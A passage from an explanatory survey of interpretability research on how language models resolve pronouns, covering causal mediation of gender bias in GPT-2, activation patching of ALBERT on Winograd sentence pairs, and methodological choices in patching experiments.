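The test sentences came from two datasets that separate teams published in 2018 to detect gender bias in coreference systems. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, which has 3,160 sentences about pairs of people identified by their occupations. The team used US labour statistics to classify the 40 occupations as stereotypically male or female. In Type 1 sentences, like the one about the nurse and the farmer, only knowledge of the world shows whom the pronoun refers to. In Type 2 sentences, the grammar also helps. Each sentence appears with a male and a female pronoun, and the pronoun's gender never determines the right answer. Yet the three coreference systems the team tested scored an average of 21.1 F1 points higher when the right answer matched the stereotype.

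In a paper also called *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) introduced the Winogender schemas, sentences that pair one of 60 occupations with another participant. In "The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though she", "she" is the paramedic if the sentence ends "knew it was too late" and the passenger if it ends "was already dead". People agreed with the intended answers 94.9% of the time. Changing only the pronoun from male to female changed a rule-based system's answer in 68% of the pairs and a neural system's in 13%.

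*WinoPron* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) reports that some paired sentences in Winogender differ before the pronoun, and that only 4 of the 120 templates use forms like "him". It introduces a corrected and larger set, on which nine systems scored about 10 F1 points lower on average than on the original. Winogender's faults probably affect Vig and colleagues less than most users of the dataset. They needed a shared prompt that ended in the pronoun and had two continuations, so they dropped every template that did not fit, which left 44 Winogender examples. They used only Type 1 sentences from WinoBias, 160 of them in the development set.

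They also filtered the examples by each model's behaviour. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, the longer version of the paper, reports that they removed every example with a negative total effect, and then the weakest quarter of the positive ones. This left 87 of the 160 WinoBias sentences for GPT-2 small and 61 for a six-layer distilled version of GPT-2. If those 61 are three quarters of the positive cases, the swap had moved the distilled model's $y$ in the stereotypical direction in about 81 of 160 sentences, which is no better than chance.

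The filter makes sense for finding components, since a head can't carry an effect that is absent. But it makes the size of the effect hard to interpret, because an average over positive cases is positive for any model. Even GPT-2 small with random weights had a total effect of 0.066 on WinoBias. The table therefore includes the unfiltered averages. The last column gives the layers, counted from 0, of the three heads with the largest indirect effects on WinoBias.

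| Model | Layers | WinoBias, filtered | WinoBias, all | Winogender, filtered | Winogender, all | Top three heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distilled | 6 | 0.118 | 0.012 | 0.081 | 0.005 | 2, 3, 3 |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 0.249 | 0.115 | 0.103 | 0.020 | 4, 5, 5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 0.774 | 0.474 | 0.322 | 0.128 | 6, 10, 10 |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 0.751 | 0.427 | 0.364 | 0.173 | 15, 16, 16 |
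| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1.049 | 0.660 | 0.342 | 0.168 | 16, 16, 17 |

The pronoun's gender has a stronger effect on larger models with or without the filter, although the increase is not steady. Vig and colleagues suggest that a larger model reproduces its training text more accurately, including the biases. But the effect on a sentence correlated only weakly (0.17 to 0.26) with how stereotyped its two occupations are. So either these datasets are too small to show the relation, or much of the effect comes from something other than the occupational stereotype.

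### A few heads in the middle layers

To locate the effect, Vig and colleagues patched the attention weights from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence, one head at a time. In GPT-2 small, a few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the rest. The effects were concentrated in a few heads at every model size and on both datasets, but not in the model with random weights. When they patched all the heads of a layer together, the middle layers again had the largest effects.

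On the nurse sentence, the three strongest heads attended to different words. Head 10 in layer 5 attended to the stereotypical candidate, from "she" to the nurse and from "he" to the farmer. Head 8 in the same layer attended to the words just after that candidate. Because those words follow the noun, their vectors can already contain information about it. Head 6 in layer 4 attended to the candidate who does not fit the stereotype. Jesse Vig had identified head 10 as a coreference head in 2019 by looking at its attention patterns. The patching result is evidence that the head's attention affects the output. Vig's observation did not provide such evidence, and neither did the attention-weight scores that Clark and colleagues used to find their BERT head.

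They then asked how many heads it takes to reproduce the effect of patching all 144 at once. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the head that increased the indirect effect most. Ten were enough, and the first six all came from layers 4 and 5. In the four smaller GPT-2 models, the number needed was 6% to 8% of all heads on WinoBias and 4% or 5% on Winogender.

Many of the other 134 heads lower the effect when patched, so the figure for all heads is a net effect, with some contributions canceling others. Ten heads chosen because they raise the effect can therefore match that figure without reproducing everything the full set does.

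BERT and its relatives gave mixed results. An encoder doesn't directly provide the probability of a two-word continuation, so Vig and colleagues tried six methods of computing it. The methods differ in which words they mask and whether they add the special tokens used in training. In BERT-large, the effect was concentrated in a few heads under one method but not under another. So the finding about middle layers applies mainly to models that predict the next word. Transformer-XL and XLNet, which Vig and colleagues also ran as next-word predictors, had concentrated effects too.

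### Whether the effects add up

In the GPT-2 models, the sum of the separate heads' indirect effects differed from the indirect effect of patching all heads together by only 0.7% to 11.3%. The direct and indirect effects also nearly added up to the total effect, which is surprising in a network with so many nonlinear steps. The indirect effect of all heads together was larger than the direct effect in every model except the distilled one. The rest of the total effect reached the output by other routes. For example, "he" may make "was caring" less probable whatever nouns came before it.

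Additivity requires the interaction to be small, so that a head's new weights change $y$ by the same amount whichever pronoun is in the text:

$$y_{\text{he}} - y_{\text{he},\,z_{\text{she}}} \approx y_{\text{she},\,z_{\text{he}}} - y_{\text{she}}$$

Vig and colleagues checked this by plotting one side against the other for every head and sentence. The fitted line had a slope of 1.04 and went through zero, with an $R^2$ of 0.78. Vaidvanathan and colleagues later explained why by showing that the interaction is limited by how far the edit moves the component, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how curved the rest of the network is between those points. Replacing one pronoun with another is a small edit, so the first two quantities are small.

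An effect that is small on average can still matter for individual heads. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads on the gender-bias task by patching in each direction, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.603. The correlation was 0.996 on a task where one word changed between singular and plural. The rankings may differ mostly among heads with effects near zero, where tiny changes can alter the order. Still, a list of the top heads for gender bias should state which sentence was the base.

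### Why the neuron experiment pointed to the first layers

Another experiment in the same paper found a quite different location. Here the text stopped before the pronoun, as in "The nurse said that", and $y$ was the probability of "he" divided by that of "she". The edit replaced the occupation with an explicitly gendered word opposite to its stereotype, such as "man" for "nurse". In the paper's example, the probability after "nurse" is 3.1% for "he" and 22.4% for "she", so $y$ is 0.14. After "man", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, so $y$ is about 13.1 and the total effect is 92.6.

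Vig and colleagues then patched individual neurons (single numbers in the vector at the occupation word). The neurons with the strongest effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer, and effects rose only slightly in the middle of the network. Patching about 4% of the neurons in GPT-2 small matched the full effect, and 57% of those neurons were in the embeddings and first layer.

The design nearly guarantees this early peak. The two texts differ only at the occupation word, so that word's embedding contains the entire difference between them. Patching the whole embedding is the same as typing "man" instead of "nurse", so it must reproduce the total effect whatever the model does next. The peak is therefore evidence of where the edit entered the network, not evidence that the first layer chooses the pronoun.

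In GPT-2 small, the neurons' separate indirect effects also summed to only 4.0, while patching all the neurons together gave an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues call this synergy, but some of it may come from measuring effects as ratios. If ten neurons each raise $y$ by half, regardless of what the others do, their separate effects of 0.5 sum to 5. Together they multiply $y$ by $1.5^{10}$, or about 57.7, which is an effect of 56.7. The ten effects would add exactly if they were measured as changes in the logarithm of $y$. This is less of a problem for the attention effects, which were much smaller.

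### Gender bias is not correct coreference

The main reservation about using this study to locate coreference is that its swap changes the pronoun's gender, which is irrelevant to the right answer in WinoBias. A head with a large indirect effect is therefore one through which irrelevant information changes the model's preference, which is different from resolving coreference. If a model resolved every sentence correctly and ignored stereotypes, the total effect would be near zero and the method would find no heads.

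The unfinished sentence also has no right answer. In "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", the pronoun could refer to either person until the next words settle it, and Vig and colleagues scored possible continuations. They therefore measured GPT-2's prediction of what follows the pronoun, which can reasonably depend on how many nurses are women. This does not measure whether GPT-2, after reading "was screaming", would link "she" to the farmer. Vig and colleagues had no check to separate bias from ability. One such check, used by Gautam and colleagues, counts a wrong answer as bias only if the system resolves the same pair of sentences correctly with some other pronoun.

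The heads may still be useful for real coreference. Matching a female pronoun with a noun associated with women gives the right answer for "Mary tried to call Paul but she", so the same head could be involved in both stereotyping and real coreference. Patching the heads in sentences where gender does determine the antecedent could test this. Gender matching would not help to choose between Paul and George, since both are men. Later work has traced the circuits behind gendered pronouns in more detail, and some of it treats the stereotype as only one of several competing mechanisms.

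Another limitation is that the pronoun experiment changed only attention weights, not value vectors. This matters less in GPT-2 than it might seem, because GPT-2 is a decoder and the two sentences are identical up to the pronoun, so it computes the same values at "nurse" and "farmer" in both runs. The patch misses only the part of the head's output that comes from the pronoun itself.

Leaving out the components outside the heads is a bigger omission. An MLP at the pronoun could contribute substantially, but patching attention weights would count its contribution only where it changes or passes on what a head does. Everything before the pronoun is identical in the two runs, so no patch between them can show what the model computed there. This includes the association between nurses and women, which must be available at or after "nurse" for the head to respond to it. Finding where a model uses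 the cue to choose the right antecedent would require keeping the pronoun fixed and changing the cue.

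## Swapping activations layer by layer in ambiguous sentences, from 2023

Yamakoshi and colleagues kept the pronoun fixed and changed the cue. They applied activation patching to encoders, swapping one vector at a time between the two sentences of a pair like the one about Paul's phone call. They then measured how far the answer shifted from George towards Paul.

The researchers were looking for signs of a situation model, psychologists' term for a reader's picture of the events behind a text, including things the text leaves out. Someone who reads that a fish ate a worm will assume the fish was hungry and the worm is now dead. Likewise, "available" points to George only if the reader understands that Paul needs George to be free.

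### The sentences

Hector Levesque and colleagues turned Winograd sentences into a 273-item test of common sense, the Winograd Schema Challenge. A classic example is "The trophy didn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", where changing "big" to "small" changes what "it" refers to. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) lists three requirements for such items: people find them easy, the cue has no statistical association with one of the answers, and a web search doesn't reveal the answer. By 2019 transformers got more than 90% of the items right, but researchers suspected the models relied on surface patterns. Sakaguchi and colleagues therefore built WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 sentences, using an algorithm to filter out items that gave away the answer.

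Yamakoshi and colleagues started with 70 sentences from the older set and 9,248 from WinoGrande. The filter had removed one sentence from many of the WinoGrande pairs, which left 1,361 complete pairs. They also excluded most of these, largely because the verb after the pronoun had to have different singular and plural forms. The final 200 pairs include 38 from the older set. Both sentences in a pair have the same number of tokens, because each vector needs a matching position in the other run.

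Each pair appears in four conditions, with a mask in place of the pronoun:

- Context cue: "Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't successful / available."
- Context plus syntax: "They tried to call George but ___ weren't successful / wasn't available."
- Syntax only: "They tried to call George but ___ weren't / wasn't ___."
- Synonyms: "Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't accessible / available."

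In the syntax-only condition, a second mask hides the cue word, so knowledge about phone calls doesn't help. In the synonym condition, both words refer to the same man, so swapping vectors should have no effect.

For some of the larger encoders, the table gives the percentage of pairs each one passed. The strict criterion requires the right answer to both sentences, while the weak one requires only a shift in the right direction.

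| Model | Context, strict | Context, weak | Syntax only, strict | Syntax only, weak | Both cues, strict | Both cues, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 15.5 | 65.0 | 81.5 | 100 | 80.5 | 99.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 12.5 | 70.0 | 64.0 | 99.0 | 66.0 | 99.5 |
| ALBERT-xlarge | 18.5 | 59.5 | 90.0 | 100 | 91.0 | 99.5 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 31.5 | 81.5 | 88.5 | 100 | 88.5 | 100 |

Random guessing would get both sentences right in 25% of the pairs. With only a context cue, most of the encoders did worse than that, because they tended to pick the same name in both sentences. In ALBERT-xxlarge, the largest ALBERT, the cue shifted the preference in the right direction in 163 pairs but changed the answer in only 63 of them.

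Yamakoshi and colleagues focused on ALBERT-xxlarge because it gave them the most correct answers to explain. The smallest BERT got only 22 pairs right. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 51.0% on the strict criterion, or 67.3% with step-by-step reasoning, but its activations were not available for swapping.

### The odds-ratio effect

Let $s_A$ be the "available" sentence, with George as the correct name $N_A$ and Paul as the incorrect name $N_B$. The preference before the swap, and the effect of the swap, are

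$$y_{\text{pre}} = \frac{P(N_A \mid s_A)}{P(N_B \mid s_A)}, \qquad E = \frac{y_{\text{pre}}}{y_{\text{post}}}, \qquad \log E = \log y_{\text{pre}} - \log y_{\text{post}}$$

where $y_{\text{post}}$ is the same ratio after one vector has come in from the "successful" run.

Suppose the model initially assigns George three times the probability of Paul, so $y_{\text{pre}} = 3$. After the swap, it assigns Paul twice the probability of George, so $y_{\text{post}} = 0.5$. The effect is 3 / 0.5 = 6, and its natural logarithm is about 1.79. A swap that changes nothing has an effect of 1 and a logarithm of zero. A negative logarithm means that the swap raised the probability of the correct name relative to the other, so the original vector had been lowering it.

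On the logarithmic scale, the effect is the change in the logit difference. If the cue is a single token, swapping its vector before the first layer is the same as typing the other word, so $\log E$ there equals $\Delta$, the difference between the two sentences' logit differences. A location where $\log E$ is close to $\Delta$ therefore carries nearly everything the cue contributes.

An effect of 6 can occur without the answer flipping, for example if the ratio falls from 12 to 2 and George stays ahead. Yamakoshi and colleagues also warn that the measure doesn't reflect the size of the probabilities. A ratio of 3 could come from probabilities of 30% and 10%, or from two tiny probabilities, in which case it may be mostly noise.

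They swapped in both directions and averaged the two effects. Their main results cover only the pairs the model got strictly right in both the context and syntax-only conditions. The statistical tests have 57 degrees of freedom, which implies 58 pairs out of 200. On these pairs the total effect of the cue has to be positive, because the model gives different and correct answers to the two sentences. The effects were similar on the larger group of pairs that met the weak criterion.

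### From the cue to the names

In sentences with a context cue, swapping the vector at the cue word in the early layers greatly changed ALBERT's answer, but this effect began to fade around layer 9. Swaps had a significant effect at the masked pronoun from layer 6, at the other words from layer 7, and at the two names from layer 9.

A swap at layer 9 can't change the information that other positions have already copied from the vector at "available", so the cue's effect can fade even if the vector still holds that information. The layer where the effect fades is therefore an estimate of when the information has been copied to other positions.

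The architecture guarantees that any encoder that gets the pairs right will show an effect that starts at the cue and ends at the mask. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at the cue, so a swap anywhere else does nothing. After the last layer, the model computes its answer from the vector at the mask, so only a swap there has any effect. The experiment's findings are therefore the layers at which the information moves and the positions it passes through.

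In ALBERT, much of the cue's effect passes through the names. Even at layer 11, close to the output, swaps at the names had a larger effect than swaps at the mask. This suggests that the cue first changes the vectors at "Paul" and "George", and that the answer moves from them to the mask very late. Other words are also involved, but they vary between sentences. In one example, the early effects were in the phrase "tried to call" and at the comma, which may collect information about the phrase before it. The researchers found no systematic effects at final full stops or at the special tokens that mark the start and end of the input.

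The paper describes the cue as affecting the other words before it affects the mask. However, the effect first becomes significant one layer earlier at the mask, which suggests the opposite order. A one-layer difference is weak evidence either way. The effect at the other words falls on different tokens in different sentences, so averaging over all of them dilutes it and could make it reach significance at a later layer.

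The pattern differed when the sentence had a syntactic cue, either alone or with a context cue. From about layer 7, swapping activations at the mask had the strongest effect, and the names and other words mattered much less. Yamakoshi and colleagues suggest that information about the verb's number reaches the mask directly, while a context cue must first combine with information from elsewhere in the sentence.

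Part of the difference has a simpler explanation. In "They tried to call George but ___ weren't", a model can prefer "They" because "George weren't" is ungrammatical. It can do this using only the verb next to the gap, without identifying who was making the call. The syntax-only condition may therefore measure agreement between neighbouring words. If so, its early peak at the mask is not evidence about how ALBERT finds an antecedent.

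The synonym pairs produced no significant effects at any position. This rules out the possibility that swapping in a vector from another sentence disturbs the model regardless of what the words mean.

### The heads on the route

To find out how the information moves, the researchers swapped the query, key and value vectors of individual attention heads, and also their outputs, which they call transformation vectors. Swapping the value at "available" changes what other positions receive from the cue, while swapping the output at "George" changes what the head adds to the residual stream there. If both swaps have the same effect, the head probably carries information from the cue to the name.

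Of ALBERT's 64 heads, 23 had a significant output effect in at least one layer and at one type of position, after correction for the number of tests. Eleven still passed at the much stricter threshold of 0.001. From these heads Yamakoshi and colleagues assembled a tentative route, with five heads as examples:

| Head | Vector swapped | Layer | $t$ statistic | Proposed job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Value at the cue | 10 | 6.1 | Moves the cue's information to other words |
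| 11 | Value at the cue | 6 | 4.9 | Moves the cue's information to other words |
| 45 | Output at the names | 8 | 6.9 | Brings it to the names |
| 53 | Output at the names | 11 | 7.1 | Brings it to the names |
| 60 | Key at the names | 11 | 8.0 | Lets the mask attend to one name |

The last step resembles the hypothetical case in which the cue changes the keys at the names. By the time head 60 compares the mask's query with those keys, the key at "George" fits better if the cue is "available", and the key at "Paul" fits better if it is "successful".

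A further experiment supports the idea that attention is mainly responsible for resolving coreference. When the researchers swapped the outputs of the attention heads at one position, in a given layer and all earlier layers, the effects were largely the same as when they swapped the whole vector.

The order of the steps is less certain. Head 8 is supposed to act early, but its reported result comes from layer 10, two layers after head 45 has written to the names. The paper also calls layer 11 the last layer, yet reports that head 53's output at the names matters there. If layer 11 is the last, this is impossible, because no attention step remains to carry the change to the mask. Perhaps the numbering differs by one between the experiments. Until someone checks, it is safer to treat these layer numbers as accurate to within one.

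The connections between heads in this chain are also inferred. Yamakoshi and colleagues tested each head separately, so they did not establish that head 45 passes on the information delivered by heads 8 and 11. They did not use path patching, which tests such connections directly. Single-head swaps also miss heads that back each other up, and when an effect needs several heads working together, the swaps attribute it to each one.

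Some heads were active with both kinds of cue. In one example sentence, head 8 carried information from the context cue to the comma at about layer 8. When only syntax was available, the same head mainly carried information from the verb to the mask. Across all the sentences, many heads had effects specific to the context condition in earlier layers, especially at the other words, while several had effects specific to the syntax condition at the mask. The researchers describe these findings as highly exploratory.

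### What a layer is in ALBERT

In BERT every layer has its own learned matrices. ALBERT uses one set of matrices for all its layers. If $h^{(\ell)}$ stands for all the vectors after $\ell$ layers, the two designs are

$$\text{BERT: } h^{(\ell+1)} = F_\ell\big(h^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad \text{ALBERT: } h^{(\ell+1)} = F\big(h^{(\ell)}\big)$$

ALBERT applies the same function $F$ at every layer, so a layer number counts how many times $F$ has been applied. If the names begin to matter at layer 9, it is because of what the vectors contain by then. The twelve layers share all their weights, so a researcher who edited the weights to change layer 9 would change every other layer too.

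Transformers that reuse their layers, called looped transformers, have become a research topic of their own. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) calls each execution of a layer a "virtual layer", so a model with 2 layers repeated 8 times has 16 virtual layers. By this count, ALBERT-xxlarge has one unique layer and 12 virtual layers.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) suggests that sharing weights across layers makes little difference to studying when something affects a model's answer. The paper measures how a change at one step of a looped model carries through to later steps. A step's contribution to the final output depends on when it runs, not on which weights it uses, so in this respect the model behaves like an ordinary deep network. Within each pass through the loop, however, the same weights transform the vectors in nearly the same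 way every time. Both findings concern other models, but they suggest that a layer profile for ALBERT can be read much like one for BERT, though it does not show which parameters are responsible for an effect.

Yamakoshi and colleagues see weight sharing as an advantage because it makes following head 8 from layer to layer meaningful. In BERT, head 8 of layer 3 and head 8 of layer 9 have nothing in common except the number. But sharing weights doesn't guarantee that a head does the same job in every layer. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) reports an experiment with looped models that predict moves through a graph. The researchers froze the shared layers and trained a small linear layer to adjust the vectors entering the loop, which was enough to steer the loop towards different moves. Activation patching then showed that attention patterns could reproduce this effect. So the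 input vectors partly determine what a set of weights does, which would explain how head 8 can serve the comma in one condition and the mask in the other.

The layer profile doesn't seem to depend on weight sharing, since RoBERTa-large, which has separate weights for each layer, had a qualitatively similar profile. However, RoBERTa-large met the strict criterion on only 25 pairs. In the head-level analysis of that model, the researchers also picked the head with the highest $t$ statistic in each layer, and choosing the maximum over many heads tends to make an effect look large.

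Model size seems to matter more. In all the encoders, information flowed from the cue to the mask. In RoBERTa-large and the three larger ALBERT models, but not in BERT-large, it also passed through the names and other words. The route through the names may therefore be specific to some encoders rather than a general way of resolving pronouns.

### Could word associations explain the result?

Yamakoshi and colleagues worry that ALBERT may choose referents by lexical shortcuts, such as preferring "pie" to "boat" before "was tasty". In that case, the heads would carry associations between words, and the model would not need to represent the situation.

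They reply that they used the filtered portion of WinoGrande, from which the algorithm had removed items that the cue word's embedding alone could solve. They also tested their own 200 pairs by choosing the candidate whose embedding was more similar to the cue's. This solved only 15.5% of the pairs with one measure of similarity and 16.5% with another. It solved 9 or 10 of the 63 pairs that ALBERT got right.

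This makes crude shortcuts unlikely, but an association may not show up in the raw embeddings. ALBERT could form a stronger association of "tasty" with pies than with boats over several layers, and the embedding check would miss it. The synonym condition doesn't rule this out, because "delicious" is associated with pies as much as "tasty" is.

A more direct test would be to remove the opening clause and see whether the model still prefers the same candidate. One could also repeat the analysis using only the pairs with two personal names, since "available" has no obvious connection to George. Other pairs involve objects, such as a bottle and a cup that could be empty or full.

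More recent results on WinoGrande give some reason for caution. Gevers and colleagues paraphrased the sentences in its validation set so that the gap came at the end, and dropped 82 that were ungrammatical or otherwise unsuitable. All ten decoders they compared did worse on the paraphrases, and memorised test items explained little of the drop. Accuracy fell from 78% to 70% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 69% to 58% for the largest OPT model, while guessing gives 50%.

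The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the scoring changed along with the sentences. For the original sentences, Gevers and colleagues inserted each candidate and scored the words after it, but for the paraphrases they scored the candidate itself. They point out that the first method can give a candidate a high score simply because the next words follow naturally from it, which is the same weakness as in the pie example. This could account for part of the drop even if the model understood the paraphrases just as well.

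Even if ALBERT uses no shortcuts, its situation model could contain very little. Yamakoshi and colleagues note that a reader can't list everything a phone call implies, so any model has to include only what the task needs. To choose between Paul and George, ALBERT might only need to connect availability with the person who receives a call. The preprint's abstract describes pathways through which situation models "are constructed", but in the published version Yamakoshi and colleagues write that they "may be constructed", which fits the evidence better.

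### Pronouns that depend on who knows what

Psychologists have since developed a kind of minimal pair that is better suited to decoders, because the cue comes before the pronoun:

- Max asked his son Gerald if he understood the assignment correctly.
- Max asked his tutor Gerald if he understood the assignment correctly.

Simovic and Chambers, in *Perspective Reasoning as a Determinant of Entities' Prominence in Discourse*, gave sentences like these to 60 people, who took "he" to be Max 12.5% of the time after "son" and 85.8% after "tutor". A father usually asks whether his son has understood something, while a student might ask a tutor to judge the student's own understanding. In both cases the reader has to consider who is likely to know the answer.

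The work began with a simpler pair of sentences. In *The Pragmatics of Characters' Mental Perspectives in Pronominal Reference Resolution*, Simovic and Chambers (2023) compared "Madeline told Anna that she remembers when the lecture starts" with "Madeline asked Anna if she remembers when the lecture starts". Readers took "she" to mean Madeline after "told" and Anna after "asked", each more than 99% of the time. People don't normally tell others what those others remember, or ask about their own memory. *Drawing on Perspective Cues in Pronoun Resolution* reports that reading-time experiments supported these judgments.

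A reader could get the same results by simply picking the subject after "told" and the object after "asked". A language model could easily learn such a rule from text. Simovic and Chambers give several arguments against this explanation. In 3,295 examples from a corpus of fiction, the pronoun referred to the subject in only 74% of the "told" cases and to the object in 88% of the "asked" cases, so the readers were far more consistent than the text. Changing the end of the sentence could also reverse the choice. In "Stella told Emily that she could have another slice of cake", readers chose Stella only 4% of the time, but with "asked Emily if she could" they chose her 91% of the time.

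Simovic and Chambers (2024), in *Exploring the flexibility of perspective reasoning*, found that background information in a preceding sentence could also reverse readers' usual choice of antecedent. In one example, Molly, who doesn't know Japanese money, asks her tour guide whether "she had enough cash to buy a sandwich". Readers took "she" to be Molly 68% of the time, compared with 10% when the preceding sentence gave no such information.

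In *The emergence of flexible perspective reasoning in large language models*, Leon Villagra, Simovic and Chambers (2025) extended this work to language models. They used sentences such as "Mary asked her daughter Sally if she understood the assignment" and a version with "tutor" in place of "daughter". They identified layers whose activations affect the choice of antecedent and perturbed those activations to test the causal link. They also compared checkpoints from different stages of training to find out when the models develop a preference for subjects and when they develop the more flexible inference. The public abstract doesn't include the models, layers or effect sizes, so nobody can yet compare the result with ALBERT's profile.

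The checkpoints could be especially useful because a model that always chooses the subject will get the "tutor" sentence right without using information about anyone's knowledge, but will get the "daughter" sentence wrong. A layer that matters for the "tutor" sentence at an early checkpoint might therefore carry only the preference for subjects. To find the layers involved in the inference, one would look for activations that move the answer towards Mary after "tutor" and towards Sally after "daughter".

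These pairs also remove an obstacle to patching decoders. In the sentences about Paul's call, a decoder's vectors at "he" are identical in both runs. Here they can differ, because the model has already processed "son" or "tutor". But the model may still not settle the referent at the pronoun, because the words after it matter too. If the sentence continued "if he liked jazz", "he" would probably refer to the tutor, just as it would to the son.

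The cue "tutor" is part of the description of Gerald, so swapping activations at "Gerald" in an early layer may change the answer simply by changing how Gerald is described. The effect at this candidate antecedent would be large, but it would not show that the model had begun to resolve the pronoun there.

### The effective position moves in decoders

In decoders too, the position where a swap works changes with depth. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested this with pairs of prompts in which an active sentence comes before an unfinished passive one:

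- Source: "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the"
- Base: "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the"

The model should continue with "linguist" in the source run and "actor" in the base run. Zhang and McCoy copied one activation at a time from the source run to the base run, at every layer and each of 14 token positions, and measured how far the output moved towards "linguist". In OLMo-2-13B, an open decoder with 13 billion parameters, the position where copying affected the output shifted from the subject ("linguist" or "actor") in the early layers to the last token in the late layers.

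The prompts contain no pronoun and no ambiguity. To complete the passive sentence, the model has to find who did the seeing and name that person again, which is closer to retrieving an antecedent than to choosing one. As in ALBERT, the architecture makes the shift start at the subject, where the prompts first differ, and end at the last token, where the model computes the next word. The depth at which the shift happens is the informative part, but the paper describes it only as a move from early to late layers.

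Zhang and McCoy also asked what a patch changes inside the activation. Their hypothesis is that the model represents a sentence as a sum of bindings, each of which joins a word to its role. If $f$ is a vector for a word, $r$ a vector for a role and $W$ a learned matrix, the difference between the two activations should be

$$h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}} = W\big((f_{\text{linguist}} - f_{\text{actor}}) \otimes r_{\text{subject}}\big)$$

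The symbol $\otimes$ stands for multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. The researchers trained a small model of this form for each layer and used it to calculate the difference instead of measuring it in a second run. These patches had almost exactly the same effects as ordinary ones, with a correlation of 0.9998 across layers and positions in OLMo. The correlations were just as high in Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. For these very regular sentences, changing who fills the subject role seems to account for what the patch does. It is unknown whether this also holds for an ambiguous "he", since a pronoun's role in its clause doesn't determine its antecedent.

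*For What Reason?* (2026) reports a similar shift for sentences in which "so" or "yet" signals whether one statement follows from another or contrasts with it. In a LLaMA model, patching attention outputs at the connective changed the answer in early to middle layers, while patching them at the last token changed it in later middle layers. Neither patch changed the answer near the top of the model.

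The two studies seem to have patched different things, which would explain why that last result may look inconsistent with the idea that the last token matters most at the end. An attention output is only what one layer adds to the residual stream. Once earlier layers have moved the information to the last token, replacing a later layer's attention output has little effect, even though replacing the whole vector would still change the answer. Patching attention outputs therefore identifies the layers where information is being moved, while patching the whole vector also works at every later layer where the information is still stored.

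## How the choice of test changes the layer that is found, from 2023

Patching attention outputs and patching whole vectors can identify different layers of the same model. In every patching study, researchers also have to choose how to alter the sentence, how to score the output, how many layers to patch at once, and which run to patch, and these choices can also change which layers they find.

Take a decoder that reads "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't available. The word 'he' refers to". Suppose its logit for George is 2 higher than its logit for Paul, and that after a researcher changes "available" to "successful", the logit difference drops to −1. The run on the original text is called the clean run and the run on the altered text the corrupted run. The researcher now copies one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, and the difference rises to 1.4. The normalised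 restoration score is the share of the lost difference that the patch brings back:

$$S = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{1.4 - (-1)}{2 - (-1)} = \frac{2.4}{3} = 0.8$$

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. The name comes from *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), which studies a model for tabular data, but researchers use the same formula for language models.

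The denominator of the score is $\Delta$, the effect of the cue on the logit difference, so the score becomes unreliable when the cue hardly affects the model. For a pair with a $\Delta$ of 0.2, a patch that shifts the output by 0.3 for some unrelated reason scores 1.5.

Scores at different locations can add up to far more than 1, so a score of 0.8 also doesn't mean that the location performs 80% of the computation. The whole vector at the last token, taken after the last layer, scores 1 in any decoder because the model computes its answer from that vector.

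### Random noise or another word

Researchers can corrupt a sentence by adding random noise to the embedding of an important word or by swapping the word for a similar one. Adding noise to "available" would remove the evidence for George, while replacing it with "successful" would also add evidence for Paul.

Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda compared the two methods in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, 145 pairs of factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They restored the MLP outputs at the last token of the landmark's name, five neighbouring layers at a time. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise, but the peak almost disappeared when they swapped the landmark. The peak with noise was two to five times as high, depending on how many layers they restored together.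 But for some arithmetic problems in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, swapping produced more concentrated effects than noise.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing because it creates vectors that did not occur in training. They tested this on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had identified three attention heads that copy the right name to the output. On ordinary sentences, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads still worked as usual and attended to "John", which was now the right name. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads put 0.26 of their attention on one name and 0.21 on the other.

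They then restored the heads that normally steer these three. This brought back the whole logit difference after a word swap (a score of 1.04), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). The noise had evidently damaged more than the information it was supposed to remove. If noise on "available" has the same effect, a high restoration score may only show where the model recovers from the damage.

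The result also depends on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that with slightly less noise than the original method used, a model can still give the correct answer, which leaves nothing to restore. They recommend swapping words rather than adding noise or setting activations to zero, since zero has no special meaning in the model.

As in the ALBERT pairs, both versions of the sentence must have the same number of tokens. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models process damaged text, excludes all examples whose two versions differ in length.

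Even with a swap, the patched activation may be inconsistent with the other activations in the run. For example, the vector at "George" may come from the "available" run while the vector at the cue still comes from the "successful" run. Replacing only some directions within a vector can also produce a vector unlike the one in either run.

### Which word to swap

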